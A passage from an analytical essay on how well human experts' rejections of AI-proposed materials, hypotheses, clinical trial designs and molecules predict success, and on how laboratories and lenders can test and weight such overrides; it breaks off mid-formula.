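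Earlier tests of predicted compounds had very different success rates. Di Gianluca and colleagues describe one by Gautier and others in which 15 of 16 compounds formed as expected, and another by Narayan and others in which none of 15 did. In *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* (2025), Prein, O'Leary and colleagues ranked candidates by how likely a laboratory was to succeed in making them. They made 7 of 16, but six of the seven were already known.

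Gautier's group kept to a family of compounds in which chemists have a well-developed sense of what will be stable, based on counting electrons. That may be why they did so well. But they also chose compounds with a large calculated energy margin. Their cleanest products lay at least 130 meV per atom below the hull, about five times the typical margin of the eight that formed in the 2026 test. Chemical knowledge and cautious use of the calculations both favor the same compounds here, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the result.

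### Are stated reasons better than habits?

Critics of GNoME and the A-Lab said they doubted the crystals because similar metals trade places at high temperature, which anyone can test by looking for a missing diffraction peak. Chemists gave no such reason for preferring popular amines, and the preference failed when somebody tested it. These cases may seem to suggest that people should trust an expert's objection when it comes with a mechanism and discount it otherwise.

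The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the disorder objection was published after detailed analysis and peer review, whereas nobody had ever defended the amine habit. The objections a chemist makes in an ordinary project meeting get much less scrutiny. At Novartis, the criteria medicinal chemists said they used had no systematic relation to those inferred by modeling their choices, so even a fluent explanation may have little to do with the actual decision.

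Unexplained habits can also be right, as the students' preference for pH 8 was. And reasoning from a sound mechanism can give the wrong answer in a particular case. One of the eight successes in the 2026 test was a compound of yttrium, aluminium and copper. Aluminium and copper share a site in a closely related compound, so a chemist who knew this could reasonably have rejected the prediction that they would occupy separate sites in the new one. The two elements did mostly separate, as predicted.

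A crystal of lutetium, nickel and tin gives a more awkward example, because there the human experts had assumed too little order. Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *New Crystal Structures Hide in Plain Sight*, a team that includes Schoop, grew fresh crystals and found that the accepted structure was wrong. The original researchers had described a highly symmetrical crystal with some tin sites only about half full. Their own report noted warning signs, including tin atoms impossibly close together. In the real crystal the tin atoms form neat pairs and the symmetry is lower. (This is disorder in where atoms sit, whereas the GNoME dispute concerns which element sits where.)

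The mistake had spread to a major database, which listed several related compounds with the same wrong structure. The correct structure was lower in energy in every calculation the team compared, by a modest 36 to 77 meV per atom, so calculations could have revealed the error if anyone had proposed the alternative. Two leading generative models also failed to generate it within the number of attempts the researchers allowed. Zhang and colleagues argue that such models should learn to stack familiar layers, as chemists do, because this structure is built that way.

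Inorganic chemists also stay close to structures they already know, a much larger habit that nobody has tested properly. Nguyen, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery*, sorted 167,500 known crystals into families of similar structures and traced their history. Of about 16,600 newly reported formulas, 83% belonged to an existing family. The share of crystals that started a new family fell from 40% in the 1930s to 2.6% in the 2010s.

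This looks like the amine habit on a grand scale, but Nguyen and colleagues defend it. A new compound that resembles known ones comes with hints about how to make it, while an isolated target offers none. That is a plausible mechanism, and it suggests that chemists have a point when they reject strange-looking predictions. In a sample of GNoME's crystals only 36% fell within known families, compared with 61% of the real crystals reported after 2010. (This sits uneasily with Cheetham and Seshadri's complaint that GNoME's crystals are too familiar. The two groups looked at different samples and used different definitions of similarity, which may account for it.)

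There is still little evidence that distance from known structures predicts failure. Among 42 of the A-Lab's targets, those classed as made in the correction were closer to known structures, on average, than those left inconclusive, but only four were inconclusive. The historical record can't settle the question, because chemists seldom tried the distant structures and published few of their failures. Settling it would take an experiment like the one Jia and colleagues ran on amines, in which researchers choose near and distant predicted structures at random and try to make them all.

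Until then, a stated reason is useful mainly because it helps a laboratory decide what to check. If a chemist says two metals will mix, a colleague can run the formula through a disorder model before melting anything, or look for the telltale peak afterwards. If a chemist says only that nobody uses a certain amine, the colleague can test it by heating it for a day.

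## Can researchers recognise a good AI-proposed hypothesis or clinical trial?

A chemist can test a doubt about an amine in a day, but a hypothesis in medicine or psychology usually takes months to test. Researchers therefore have to turn down most ideas on judgement alone, and AI is giving them more ideas to judge. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists for *AI in Science*, a report from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages, such as experiments and data collection. The survey recruited scientists through online panels, so it may include too many heavy AI users. A longer backlog also doesn't show that the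 extra ideas came from AI or were worth testing.

Scientists probably do much of this rejecting before anyone writes a proposal. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists often asked what to investigate when exploring a new direction, but when developing a specific research question, they typically supplied the idea themselves and asked ChatGPT to refine or evaluate it.

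Extra ideas are only useful if somebody can pick out the better ones. Suppose a laboratory can test 10 ideas a year and chooses the ones its scientists rate highest. If ratings and true quality both follow a bell curve, the ideas it tests will be better than the average idea by

gain = r × i

measured in standard deviations of quality. Here r is the correlation between the ratings and the true quality, and i depends on how selective the laboratory is. It is about 0.8 for choosing the top half and 1.75 for choosing the top tenth. If r is 0.5, going from 20 ideas to 100 raises the gain from 0.4 to almost 0.9. If r is zero, the laboratory gains nothing from having 100 ideas, or 1,000. So it matters a great deal how well scientists' ratings predict results.

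### Ideas from their own papers

The largest collection of ratings comes from *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*. The researchers collected preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and had a language model extract the puzzle each one addressed without revealing the authors' own hypothesis. Then 26 language models proposed hypotheses about these puzzles. Each preprint's authors received five hypotheses and rated each one's novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, as well as their own willingness to pursue it. In total, 6,749 scientists gave 25,139 sets of ratings. The models included GPT-4o, o3 and DeepSeek R1. Newer models have since overtaken all of them.

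An extra point for probability raised a scientist's willingness to pursue an idea about two and a half times as much as an extra point for novelty. Scientists also preferred ideas that resembled their own, even among ideas they had rated equally. On a scale from no resemblance to identical, an increase of a tenth of the range counted about as much as one extra point for novelty. The researchers call resemblance the strongest single driver, but that depends on the units, because their figure compares the two ends of the scale and real ideas differ much less than that.

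This preference may reflect useful private information rather than vanity. The researchers had already studied the puzzle, so they often had data on whether something like their own hypothesis was true. However, most of the effect of that information should have shown up in the probability rating.

Scientists with more citations in their field were less willing to pursue AI ideas, mostly in the social sciences. There, willingness dropped as much from the least to the most cited scientist as it did when an idea was rated 1.6 points less likely to be true. In the other three fields, the drop was less than a quarter as large and could easily be due to chance. Among the least cited scientists, willingness didn't differ measurably between fields.

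### Was the scepticism earned?

The researchers count seniority among the sources of bias in how scientists respond to AI ideas. The AI's hypotheses got their lowest ratings for novelty, feasibility and probability in the social sciences, where senior scientists were sceptical of them. The researchers think models struggle there because the field has many competing interpretations. The low ratings can't independently justify the scepticism, because they came from the same scientists. Nobody tested the hypotheses, so the scientists may have judged them correctly or underrated them.

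Low quality also can't explain why senior scientists were less willing than junior ones to pursue ideas that they had rated just as highly. The two groups gave much the same quality ratings, and the researchers took those ratings into account when they measured the effect of seniority.

The senior scientists may have had better ideas to pursue. A professor with a full laboratory and a long list of projects should be more selective than a new postdoc, and that wouldn't be a bias. They may also have foreseen a difficulty that the three ratings didn't cover, such as an organisation that never shares its records. Or they may have distrusted AI, although scientists who had used it more in their own research were no more willing to pursue its ideas. Since the participants rated only AI ideas, the study can't show whether senior scientists would have been equally reluctant to pursue a colleague's.

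Every model proposed null hypotheses, which predict that something has no effect, far less often than human authors did. This weakness doesn't depend on anyone's ratings, and it gives some support to a scientist who suspects that a model predicts effects too often. It's a reason to consider the model's hypotheses less probable in general, but it doesn't help to choose between them.

### Carrying the ideas out

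Researchers have to carry out ideas, including poorly rated ones, to find out whether ratings predict results. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) did this in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* for research on prompting language models, which means wording and organising the instructions the models receive. They note that earlier studies had each carried out only one or two AI-generated ideas.

The study used ideas from human researchers and from an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all of which experts had rated in earlier research. The team randomly assigned 24 AI ideas and 19 human ones to 43 researchers, one each, within topics the researchers had chosen. Each researcher spent an average of 103 hours turning the idea into experiments and a short paper. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas came from.

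The table shows average scores out of 10. Before the experiments, "effectiveness" means how well the reviewers expected the method to work, and afterwards, how well it worked.

| Score | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
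| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Beforehand, reviewers clearly preferred the AI ideas. Afterwards the human ideas were ahead on every score, though with only 43 projects that lead could be due to chance. The AI ideas' larger drop is much harder to explain by chance. So these experts had been too generous to AI ideas, the opposite of what one would expect from people who distrust machines. (They hadn't known which ideas came from AI.)

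The ratings were also a poor guide to which ideas would do well. The correlation between an idea's overall score before and after was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ones. For effectiveness, the correlations were 0.17 and 0.02 respectively. The samples are small, so the true correlation for the AI ideas' overall scores could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.3. Disagreement among reviewers would also pull the correlations towards zero. But if 0.16 is about right, a laboratory that tested only the top-rated tenth of its ideas would gain just 0.28 standard deviations.

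Si and colleagues looked for the cause in the reviewers' comments. Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that a method would work and judged how interesting it would be if it did. Afterwards they noticed missing comparisons, heavy computing requirements and gains too small to matter. Some AI ideas had also impressed reviewers with impractical plans. Six of them included evaluations by people, such as native speakers of several languages, which the participants replaced with automatic evaluations to save time and money. Leaving out those six ideas didn't change the result.

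Participants spent an average of 94 hours on AI ideas and 113 on human ones, which may have made the AI ideas look a little worse. However, reviewers rated the code equally good for both and thought both sets of papers were equally faithful to the original ideas.

To keep the comparison fair, participants weren't allowed to change the core method, although scientists normally do. Li and Chen (2026) point out in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* that the idea in a published paper is rarely the one the project began with, because researchers revise it when early results expose a problem. A rough idea that a good researcher could have repaired would therefore have scored badly in this experiment. An expert who accepts such an idea may be judging what it could become, and no study of unrevised ideas can test that judgement.

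The results may not apply to other fields or to newer models. The final scores are also opinions, though the reviewers had seen what happened when somebody tried the idea.

### Grading ideas by what came next

Carrying out 43 ideas took more than 4,000 hours of work. To test ideas with much less work, *HINDSIGHT* (Jiang, 2026) proposes having an AI suggest them using only older papers, then checking whether researchers later published something similar.

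Jiang set the cut-off at June 2023 and had a Llama language model write 200 ideas in 10 areas of AI research. For half of them the model could search earlier papers, and for the other half it received only the name of the topic. A program compared each idea with 27,589 papers published between June 2023 and December 2025. Every paper has an impact score:

impact = 0.6 × citations (scaled from 0 to 1) + 0.4 if it appeared at a top conference

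An idea gets the score of the highest-impact paper that closely resembles it, or zero if no paper does. Ideas written with access to earlier papers averaged 0.297, compared with 0.119 for those written without it.

Ideas written with access to earlier papers had a median score of 0.403. A paper at a top conference gets 0.4 before anyone cites it, so the typical idea in this group almost certainly got its score by matching one top-conference paper with few citations for its field. Ideas in this group matched an average of nine papers each, and only the best match counts, so an idea on a crowded topic has more chances to score well. The model's training data also ran until December 2023, six months after the cut-off, so it could have included some of the papers the ideas were supposed to anticipate, although Jiang treats those months as a safety margin.

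HINDSIGHT doesn't use human ratings, but someone could easily grade experts' rejections in the same way, and the result would be circular. Suppose 30 of 100 ideas would work, and a field pursues only the 12 that suit its habits. The other 18 score zero because nobody tried them. An expert who shares those habits and rejects the same 18 will seem to have been right about all of them. By this standard, the amines that inorganic chemists neglected would also have been bad choices, but when somebody tested them, they worked about as often as the popular ones.

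Jiang acknowledges this conformity bias and considers it an acceptable trade-off. But it undermines one of the paper's main findings, that ideas an AI judge rated as more novel were less likely to match influential later papers (a correlation of −0.29). An idea unlike other people's will match fewer of their papers, whether or not it is good.

### Ideas that nobody published

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to find out whether AI-proposed ideas that don't match published research are bad or merely neglected. Six language models wrote over 90,000 proposals in four areas of AI research, using literature up to the end of 2025. The researchers compared the proposals with papers published between January and August 2026. The proposals matched the papers' ideas only 18% as well as the papers' ideas matched one another.

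Eleven experienced reviewers then assessed 96 of the proposals and 96 of the 2026 papers without knowing which were which. For expected success, they gave the papers 71 out of 100, the proposals that matched a 2026 paper 54, and the proposals that matched none 47. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched proposals were weaker directions rather than overlooked opportunities.

That conclusion relies on reviewers' forecasts of success, and similar forecasts barely predicted results in the study that carried out the ideas. Each group had only 48 proposals, so some of the gap between 54 and 47 could be chance. The published papers also had an advantage, because their authors had presumably dropped ideas that didn't work.

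Proposals from Llama 4 Scout, an older model, matched more human ideas than those from any of the other five models, but reviewers gave them the lowest overall ratings, 22.5 compared with 36 to 47 for the others. Unless the reviewers were badly wrong, a model can propose ideas that a field goes on to publish without proposing them well.

Reviewers also correctly labelled 86% of the AI proposals as AI-generated, though they mislabelled 39% of the human papers the same way. Any bias against work they believed was AI-generated would have lowered the AI proposals' scores, and the study can't separate this effect from a real difference in quality.

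They may have recognised a familiar pattern. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) gave nine language models the earlier work behind 11,683 published papers and asked for new ideas. Between 47% and 64% of the models' ideas started from a need to connect separate lines of research, compared with 12% of the ideas in the real papers. If model and human ideas were mixed in equal numbers, an idea of this kind would have at least a 79% chance of coming from a model.

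An expert who has read dozens of such proposals may start rejecting them on sight. That would be reasonable if such ideas usually fail. If they don't, the expert is rejecting them for their style, much as a medicinal chemist rejects a molecule that looks wrong. The study didn't carry out any of the proposals, so it doesn't show whether they usually fail.

### Judging a proposed clinical trial

Checking an AI proposal costs more when it requires a clinical trial. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* says that AI systems can propose new drug candidates at scale, but that testing remains slow and costly, and scientists are unlikely to pay for it without good reason to expect a result. AI can also help plan the trial itself by suggesting who should be eligible, finding patients who qualify, or forecasting whether the treatment will succeed. Investigators can reject any of these suggestions,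 and some rejections are much easier to check than others.

Patient matching is the easiest kind of AI suggestion to check. If an AI system says that a patient meets a trial's written criteria and a research nurse disagrees, a colleague can settle most disputes by reading the medical record. The nurse may also know that the patient lives four hours away and can't come every week. This is private information, which the patient can confirm by phone.

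A disagreement about the criteria themselves is harder to check. Suppose an AI system suggests admitting patients with mild kidney disease and the investigator refuses, fearing side effects. If the drug is already in use, records may show how such patients did on it. But the records could make the drug look safer than it is, because doctors may have prescribed it to patients who were otherwise healthy. A new drug has no such records. The trial could settle the question by admitting some of these patients under close monitoring, if an ethics committee agreed that the risk was acceptable.

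Researchers can compare forecasts of a trial's success with its result, because a completed trial either meets its main goal or doesn't. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better. If the AI gave a trial a 40% chance of success, the investigator gave it 70%, and it failed, the AI would score 0.16 and the investigator 0.49.

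One trial is very little evidence of who forecasts better, though. An investigator who correctly sorts trials into those with a 70% chance and those with a 30% chance would average 0.21, compared with 0.25 for someone who says 50% every time. Scores vary so much from trial to trial that it would take about 84 trials for this advantage to reach twice its standard error. Few investigators lead that many trials in a career, so most have little chance to learn how good their forecasts are. A hospital network or a funder could learn much faster by recording forecasts from many investigators, and from an AI system, before each trial starts.

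Even then, the scores would cover only trials that somebody decided to run. A chemist might test a random sample of rejected molecules, but few funders could afford to do the same with rejected trials. A funder that can't pay for every proposal it considers borderline could draw lots among them, so that at least some of the trials its reviewers doubted would produce results.

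## How can the knowledge behind a rejection be captured and used?

When a chemist rejects a molecule for a good reason, that reason usually improves only the one decision. A company could preserve some of that judgement by training a model on its chemists' choices, or by having experts assemble examples from which a model can infer the rule they follow. Both methods capture what the experts think, but someone has to test some of the rejected suggestions to find out whether the experts are right.

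### Learning from paired choices

In *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning*, Choung and colleagues (2023) collected more than 5,000 choices from 35 chemists at Novartis over several months. Each question showed two molecules and asked which one the chemist would follow up in an early search for a drug. The researchers kept the question vague so that the chemists would answer quickly and by feel. They used pairs because people who rate items one at a time tend to anchor on an arbitrary starting value.

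The model treats molecules like chess players, whose ratings predict who will win. Each molecule has a score s, and only the difference between two scores matters:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

This S-shaped function, called a sigmoid, turns any difference into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. (The published software reverses the sign, so lower scores are better.) A neural network calculates each molecule's score from its structure, and training adjusts the network until the probabilities fit the chemists' choices. The model can then score molecules that no chemist has looked at.

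The researchers measured its accuracy with the AUROC, on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The score rose from 0.6 with 1,000 answers to above 0.74 with 5,000, and was still rising when the data ran out.

Disagreement among the chemists limits how accurately a model can predict their choices. In two pilot rounds, groups of 9 and 14 chemists all judged the same 200 pairs of molecules. Their agreement beyond chance (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.40 in the first round and 0.32 in the second, so two chemists picked the same molecule roughly 70% and 66% of the time. Even a model that always picked the majority's favourite would therefore match a given chemist's choice only about 66–82% of the time.

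The chemists agreed with their own earlier choices more than with each other's, with a kappa of about 0.6 on repeated pairs, so part of their disagreement came from stable personal preferences. The model can't use these preferences because, in the main rounds, the researchers showed each pair to only one chemist and treated all 35 as a single source. If one chemist avoids a ring system because it ruined a past project, the model mostly averages out that preference. This helps if the chemist is prejudiced, but loses useful information if the ring system does cause problems.

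### What the score leaves out

Choung and colleagues showed that the score's correlation with standard chemical properties never exceeded 0.4, so it isn't just a copy of an existing measure. The score also separated approved drugs from molecules that a computer had assembled by brute force, although much of this separation may be due to the drugs' larger size. The researchers didn't test whether the molecules that chemists prefer work better in the laboratory.

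In an outside trial of the model, Practical Cheminformatics' *Getting Inside the Mind of the Medicinal Chemist with Machine Learning* (2023) compared its scores for 1,935 marketed drugs with those for 2,000 random molecules from the medicinal chemistry literature. The typical literature molecule scored better than the typical drug. The blog's author found this unsurprising, because the training pairs came from the same literature. The model's developers replied that many of the drugs were sugars, steroids and other natural products unlike anything in a modern project. Both explanations are plausible, but they also imply that the score favours what chemists are used to, and Lowe's metformin example shows that a very good drug can fall outside that range.

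The author also doubted that the score added much to QED, an older formula for drug-likeness built from simple properties, and preferred a tool that was easy to understand. The developers answered that users should first remove molecules containing chemical groups known to cause problems, as Novartis had done. After that step, their score could still distinguish bizarre molecules from ordinary ones, while QED no longer could.

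A program that searches for high-scoring molecules can find ones that score well only because the score is wrong. When Choung and colleagues let a molecule generator optimise the score without limit, some of the results were odd or chemically invalid. They therefore recommend stopping once scores approach the edge of the range seen in training.

Language models don't seem to learn chemists' preferences from their training text. In *A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities*, Mirza, Alampara and colleagues (2025) gave several models 1,000 of the Novartis pairs as part of a test called ChemBench. The models often did no better than guessing. Yet on a broad set of other chemistry questions, the best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, got almost twice as many right as the best human chemist in the study.

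Perhaps chemists seldom write their preferences down. But the models also read each molecule as a string of letters and symbols rather than a drawing, and they did badly on other questions that depend on structure. For example, o1-preview correctly predicted the number of signals in a molecule's nuclear magnetic resonance spectrum only 22% of the time. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better on both tasks.

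### Asking for the reason

A preference recorded on its own also omits the project it was made for. *Metis* describes a program that collects chemists' feedback on AI-designed molecules and can display project information beside each structure, because a chemist may want quite different things from one project to the next. *In Search of Beautiful Molecules* proposes a weekly panel in which chemists choose between paired molecules using a short list of criteria: ease of synthesis, risks in the body, novelty and clinical plausibility.

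Chemists can also answer narrower questions that have a right answer. In *Human-in-the-loop active learning for goal-oriented molecule generation*, three chemists used a slider to rate how strongly they agreed that a generated molecule would act on a particular dopamine receptor. Retraining the model on their answers brought its predictions closer to a reference score, although that score was calculated rather than measured in a laboratory.

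*FRAGMENTA* (Suzuki and LaBarbera, 2025) uses language-model agents to draw out a chemist's reasons. If a comment is as vague as "make it better", an agent asks what should change and by how much. Other agents store the answer and rewrite the scoring function that steers a molecule generator. In a seven-month trial with two chemists in a cancer laboratory, using the agents produced nearly twice as many molecules with good docking scores as the usual arrangement, in which an engineer turns the chemist's comments into code. Nobody measured whether those molecules bind, so the trial doesn't show whether the chemists' reasons were good.

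### Finding the rule in an expert's examples

Experts who can't state a rule may still be able to assemble the cases that taught it to them. *Materials Expert-Artificial Intelligence for Materials Discovery* (Liu, Jovanovic and colleagues, 2023) describes one version of this approach, called ME-AI. The team, which included Leslie Schoop, one of the A-Lab's critics, studied crystals in which one layer of atoms forms a flat square grid, or square net. Some of these crystals are topological semimetals, in which two bands of electron energies cross along a line, giving the material unusual electrical properties.

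The chemists on the team already had a rule of thumb for spotting them, the tolerance factor:

t = (distance between neighbouring atoms in the net) / (distance from the net to the nearest atom outside it)

A small t means the net is fairly isolated from the rest of the crystal, which favours a topological semimetal. A cutoff of about 0.96 best separates the two kinds of crystal, but they overlap near 1, where the rule is little help.

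The experts listed 879 square-net compounds and described each one with 12 features, such as the two distances above and how strongly the atoms attract electrons. They labelled each compound by comparing its measured or calculated band structure with that of an idealised square net. The researchers then trained a Gaussian process on 861 of the compounds. This method predicts a compound's label from the labels of similar compounds, and here it also learned which combinations of features to use to measure similarity.

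Five pairs of features stood out, and the researchers turned each pair into a ratio or a product. One was the tolerance factor, which the model recovered without being told about it, although the experts had made this easier by including both distances among only 12 features. The other four descriptors were new. One of them, which compares the spacing of the net with the size of its atoms, separated the two kinds of crystal better than the tolerance factor did. The other three suggested that hypervalent bonding, in which more than two atoms share electrons, matters for these materials, a connection chemists had not made before. A stricter test would be to predict new compounds from these descriptors and then make them.

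The descriptors also exposed mistakes in the experts' labels. When Liu and colleagues plotted the compounds using two of the descriptors, a few dozen sat among compounds with the opposite label. After new calculations, the team corrected 48 labels, about 5% of the total. They could do this because a label such as "topological semimetal" describes the compound and, unlike a chemist's preference, can be checked by anyone with the right software. A company that wants to capture a chemist's sense of which compounds are unstable would therefore do better to ask the chemist to label past compounds as stable or unstable than to ask which ones they like.

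### Trying what the expert rejected

Neither method shows how the rejected suggestions would have turned out. A laboratory could collect the missing results itself:

1. Decide in advance what counts as success, and which suggestions are too dangerous or too expensive to try.
2. Record the AI's score for each suggestion, the expert's decision and the expert's reason.
3. Pick rejected suggestions to try at random. If the expert picks them, they will probably be the ones the expert nearly accepted.
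4. Mix them with accepted suggestions, so that the people running the tests don't know which are which and put equal effort into both.

Suppose a laboratory tries 100 rejected and 100 accepted suggestions, and 20 of the rejected and 35 of the accepted ones succeed. If the expert's decisions were unrelated to success, a gap this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. The true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 27 percentage points. The expert's decisions therefore very probably help predict success, and a laboratory that can't try everything should start with the suggestions the expert accepts.

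The result doesn't show how many good suggestions the expert throws away, because that also depends on how often they reject. Here are the estimates for 1,000 suggestions:

| | Expert rejects 800 | Expert rejects 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Good suggestions in total | 230 | 320 |
| Good suggestions rejected | 160 (70%) | 40 (13%) |
| Bad suggestions rejected | 640 of 770 (83%) | 160 of 680 (24%) |

The expert who rejects 800 suggestions loses most of the good ones, but this can still be the right decision. If a success is worth four times the cost of a test, testing an accepted suggestion returns 1.4 times its cost on average, while testing a rejected one returns only 0.8 times. If a success is worth ten times the cost, the rejected suggestions are worth testing too, and the expert is too strict.

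Nor does the gap show that the expert had private information. Suppose the laboratory sorts the same 200 results by the AI's score:

| AI's score | Rejected suggestions that succeeded | Accepted suggestions that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| High | 8 of 20 (40%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |
| Low | 12 of 80 (15%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| All | 20 of 100 | 35 of 100 |

Among suggestions with similar scores, the expert's decision makes no difference. The entire 15-point gap arises because the expert mostly rejected suggestions the AI had already scored low, so the laboratory could have used the score alone. If a gap remained within each row, the expert's decisions would be adding information that the score lacks.

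The reasons for rejection can reveal bias that the totals don't show. Suppose the expert rejected 50 of the 100 compounds because they would break down in acid and the other 50 because they looked unfamiliar. If 4 of the first group and 16 of the second succeeded, the stability objection is a good one, but the unfamiliar compounds did nearly as well as the accepted ones (32% against 35%). With only 50 unfamiliar compounds tested, their true success rate could be well below or above 35%, so the laboratory should test more of them before telling the expert to drop that objection.

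A hospital can't give patients a drug that their doctor thinks will harm them just to test the doctor's judgement. But it could choose overrides at random for closer follow-up, or for a second opinion before treatment starts.

### Tying overrides to something specific

Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, ran a field experiment in which human evaluators and an algorithm assessed loan applications together. The researchers varied whether the evaluators had limited or rich information and whether they could see the algorithm's rationale. The evaluators and the algorithm made better decisions together than either did alone.

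The gains came from a small number of cases. Lu explains in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* that the algorithm was already very accurate, and that decisions got worse when evaluators disagreed with it too often. Disagreement helped mainly when evaluators noticed inconsistencies in the algorithm's output, such as highlighted factors that didn't fit together. Seeing the rationale hardly changed how often they disagreed, but it helped them disagree in the right cases. They turned away fewer qualified borrowers without approving significantly more who would default. According to Lu, human intervention improved outcomes only when it was based on identifiable signals rather than intuition.

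Lu recommends that banks set rules for when staff may override the algorithm and regularly review how those overrides affect both kinds of mistake. A laboratory could let a chemist reject a suggestion without testing it if the chemist names a fact the AI lacked or an inconsistency in its reasoning. For any other objection, the laboratory would run a cheap test before deciding.

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a lender in China that already requires its loan officers to give written reasons for their decisions. The lender's AI uses over 20,000 variables to recommend whether to lend, how much and at what rate. A loan officer then meets the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the final decision. The researchers compared the profit on loans approved in 2024 with the profit they calculated the lender would have made on the AI's terms.

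On average the officers added to profit, and they added more when their notes contained information that is hard to put into a database, such as whether the family would help with repayments or why the business had been sued. The gain was about 0.2–0.5% of the amount lent. Officers added less when they shared a hometown with the borrower, had fallen behind colleagues in the number of loans approved, or asked for figures that the AI had already processed. The researchers treat the last of these as a sign of algorithm aversion. These are associations, and the study covers only approved loans, so it can't show whether applicants the officers rejected would have repaid.

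Strict limits on overriding could also do harm. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier field experiment by Costello and others in which some lenders received more freedom to depart from a machine's trade credit recommendations. Credit risk fell further on average for those lenders. Experts also make some sound judgements that they can't explain. A rule against unexplained overrides would have excluded the judgements of the neonatal nurses who could spot an infection before they could say how.

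Requiring a reason also encourages people to make one up, as hospitals found when doctors clicked whatever option would close an alert. The form should probably include the option "I can't say why". The laboratory can then test a sample of those rejections, as it does with others. If they are right unusually often, it can interview the expert about specific cases to find out which cues the expert is using.

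### Who pays for an override?

Experts will record honest rejections only if doing so doesn't hurt them. BlueSky Thinking's *Workers Are Punished For Overriding AI Decisions* describes an experiment by Kremer, de Véricourt and Nikpayam in which workers received an AI's recommendation and managers then set their bonuses. Managers cut the bonuses of workers who overrode the AI, even when the workers' own decisions turned out better. People who expect this have good reason to follow the AI and keep their doubts to themselves, and the organisation then loses the information it wanted to record.

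Rewarding results also has side effects. In July 2024 the Chinese lender began to judge its officers explicitly on whether their loans defaulted, as well as on how many they approved. The officers' local knowledge then added more to profit, and personal ties and sales pressure did less damage. But the losses linked to algorithm aversion and tiredness grew.

Rewarding chemists only for the results of accepted suggestions also makes rejection the safe choice, because no one learns whether a rejected molecule would have worked. Testing a random sample of rejected molecules would change this. A laboratory could ask chemists to estimate the probability of success with every decision, then grade those forecasts on both the accepted molecules and the sample of rejected ones. A chemist would lose marks for dismissing a good molecule as hopeless, but not for giving it a 30% chance and rejecting it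 because better ones were available.

### Copying the expert's mistakes

The main objection to training a model on experts' choices is that it will copy their biases. This seems to have happened when Jia and colleagues trained models on reactions that chemists had chosen.

One benefit of copying chemists' preferences is that the model should remove much of the noise in their judgments, as Goldberg's formulas did for clinicians. But the model keeps any bias the chemists share, and that bias may do more damage there than in the chemists' own decisions. Chemists disagree, so when one dismisses a molecule, another may defend it. Novartis uses its model to filter large sets of compounds without manual review, so no chemist reconsiders a molecule with a bad score.

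Some evaluations can't detect the problem. In *From Blind Guess to Informed Judgment*, Yu, Hu and colleagues (2026) turned expert rules about alloys into training data for small language models. They graded the trained models on how closely their scores matched those of two larger language models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. If both larger models make the same mistake, a small model gets a better grade for repeating it.

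The reply to the objection is that laboratory results can correct what the model learned from people. In *E-GuARD*, Palmacci, Nahal and colleagues (2025) did part of this. They wanted to predict which compounds interfere with laboratory tests but had few measured examples, so they added computer-generated molecules to the training data. In some versions, they used the Novartis score in place of a chemist to choose these molecules. They then checked the predictions against measured interference and found clear improvements over models trained without the extra molecules. That comparison covers the whole procedure, so it doesn't show how much the Novartis score contributed.

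A more direct correction is to train a model to predict success itself, using the expert's judgement as one input. As in the method that groups cases the algorithms can't tell apart, a judgement unrelated to the outcome then gets little or no weight. The training data must include rejected suggestions, and each result must count in proportion to the number of suggestions it represents. If the expert rejected 800 of 1,000 suggestions and the laboratory tried 100 of those and 100 of the 200 accepted ones, each result from a rejected suggestion counts eight times and each result from an accepted one counts twice. If 20 of the rejected suggestions tried and 35 of the accepted ones succeeded, the estimated success rate for the full list is 23%. Counting every result equally would give 27.5%, because accepted suggestions make up half of the results but only a fifth of the list.

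An experimental result can correct an expert's judgement only if it measures the property the expert was judging. A laboratory can find out within days whether a compound dissolves, but may need years to find out whether it harms the liver. If a chemist rejects soluble compounds because they look toxic, a model trained on solubility results will learn to give those rejections little weight, even though the chemist may be right about the toxicity.

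## How much is an expert's veto worth as the AI improves?

A model that takes an expert's judgement as an input has to learn how much weight to give it, and the right weight changes over time. A chemist whose doubts were valuable against one generation of software may add little to the next, even if the chemist's own skill hasn't declined. The arithmetic for setting the weight comes from economic forecasting, where people often have two forecasts of the same thing. In *Combining forecasts*, Clemen (1989) credits work by Reid and by Bates and Granger in the late 1960s with the first general method for combining them optimally.

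### Weighing two estimates

Suppose an expert and an AI system each estimate how well a compound will dissolve. Both are unbiased, meaning that their errors average out to zero. The expert's typical error (the standard deviation) is e, the AI's is a, and r is the correlation between the two. If w is the weight on the expert,

combined estimate = w × expert's estimate + (1 − w) × AI's estimate

and its average squared error is

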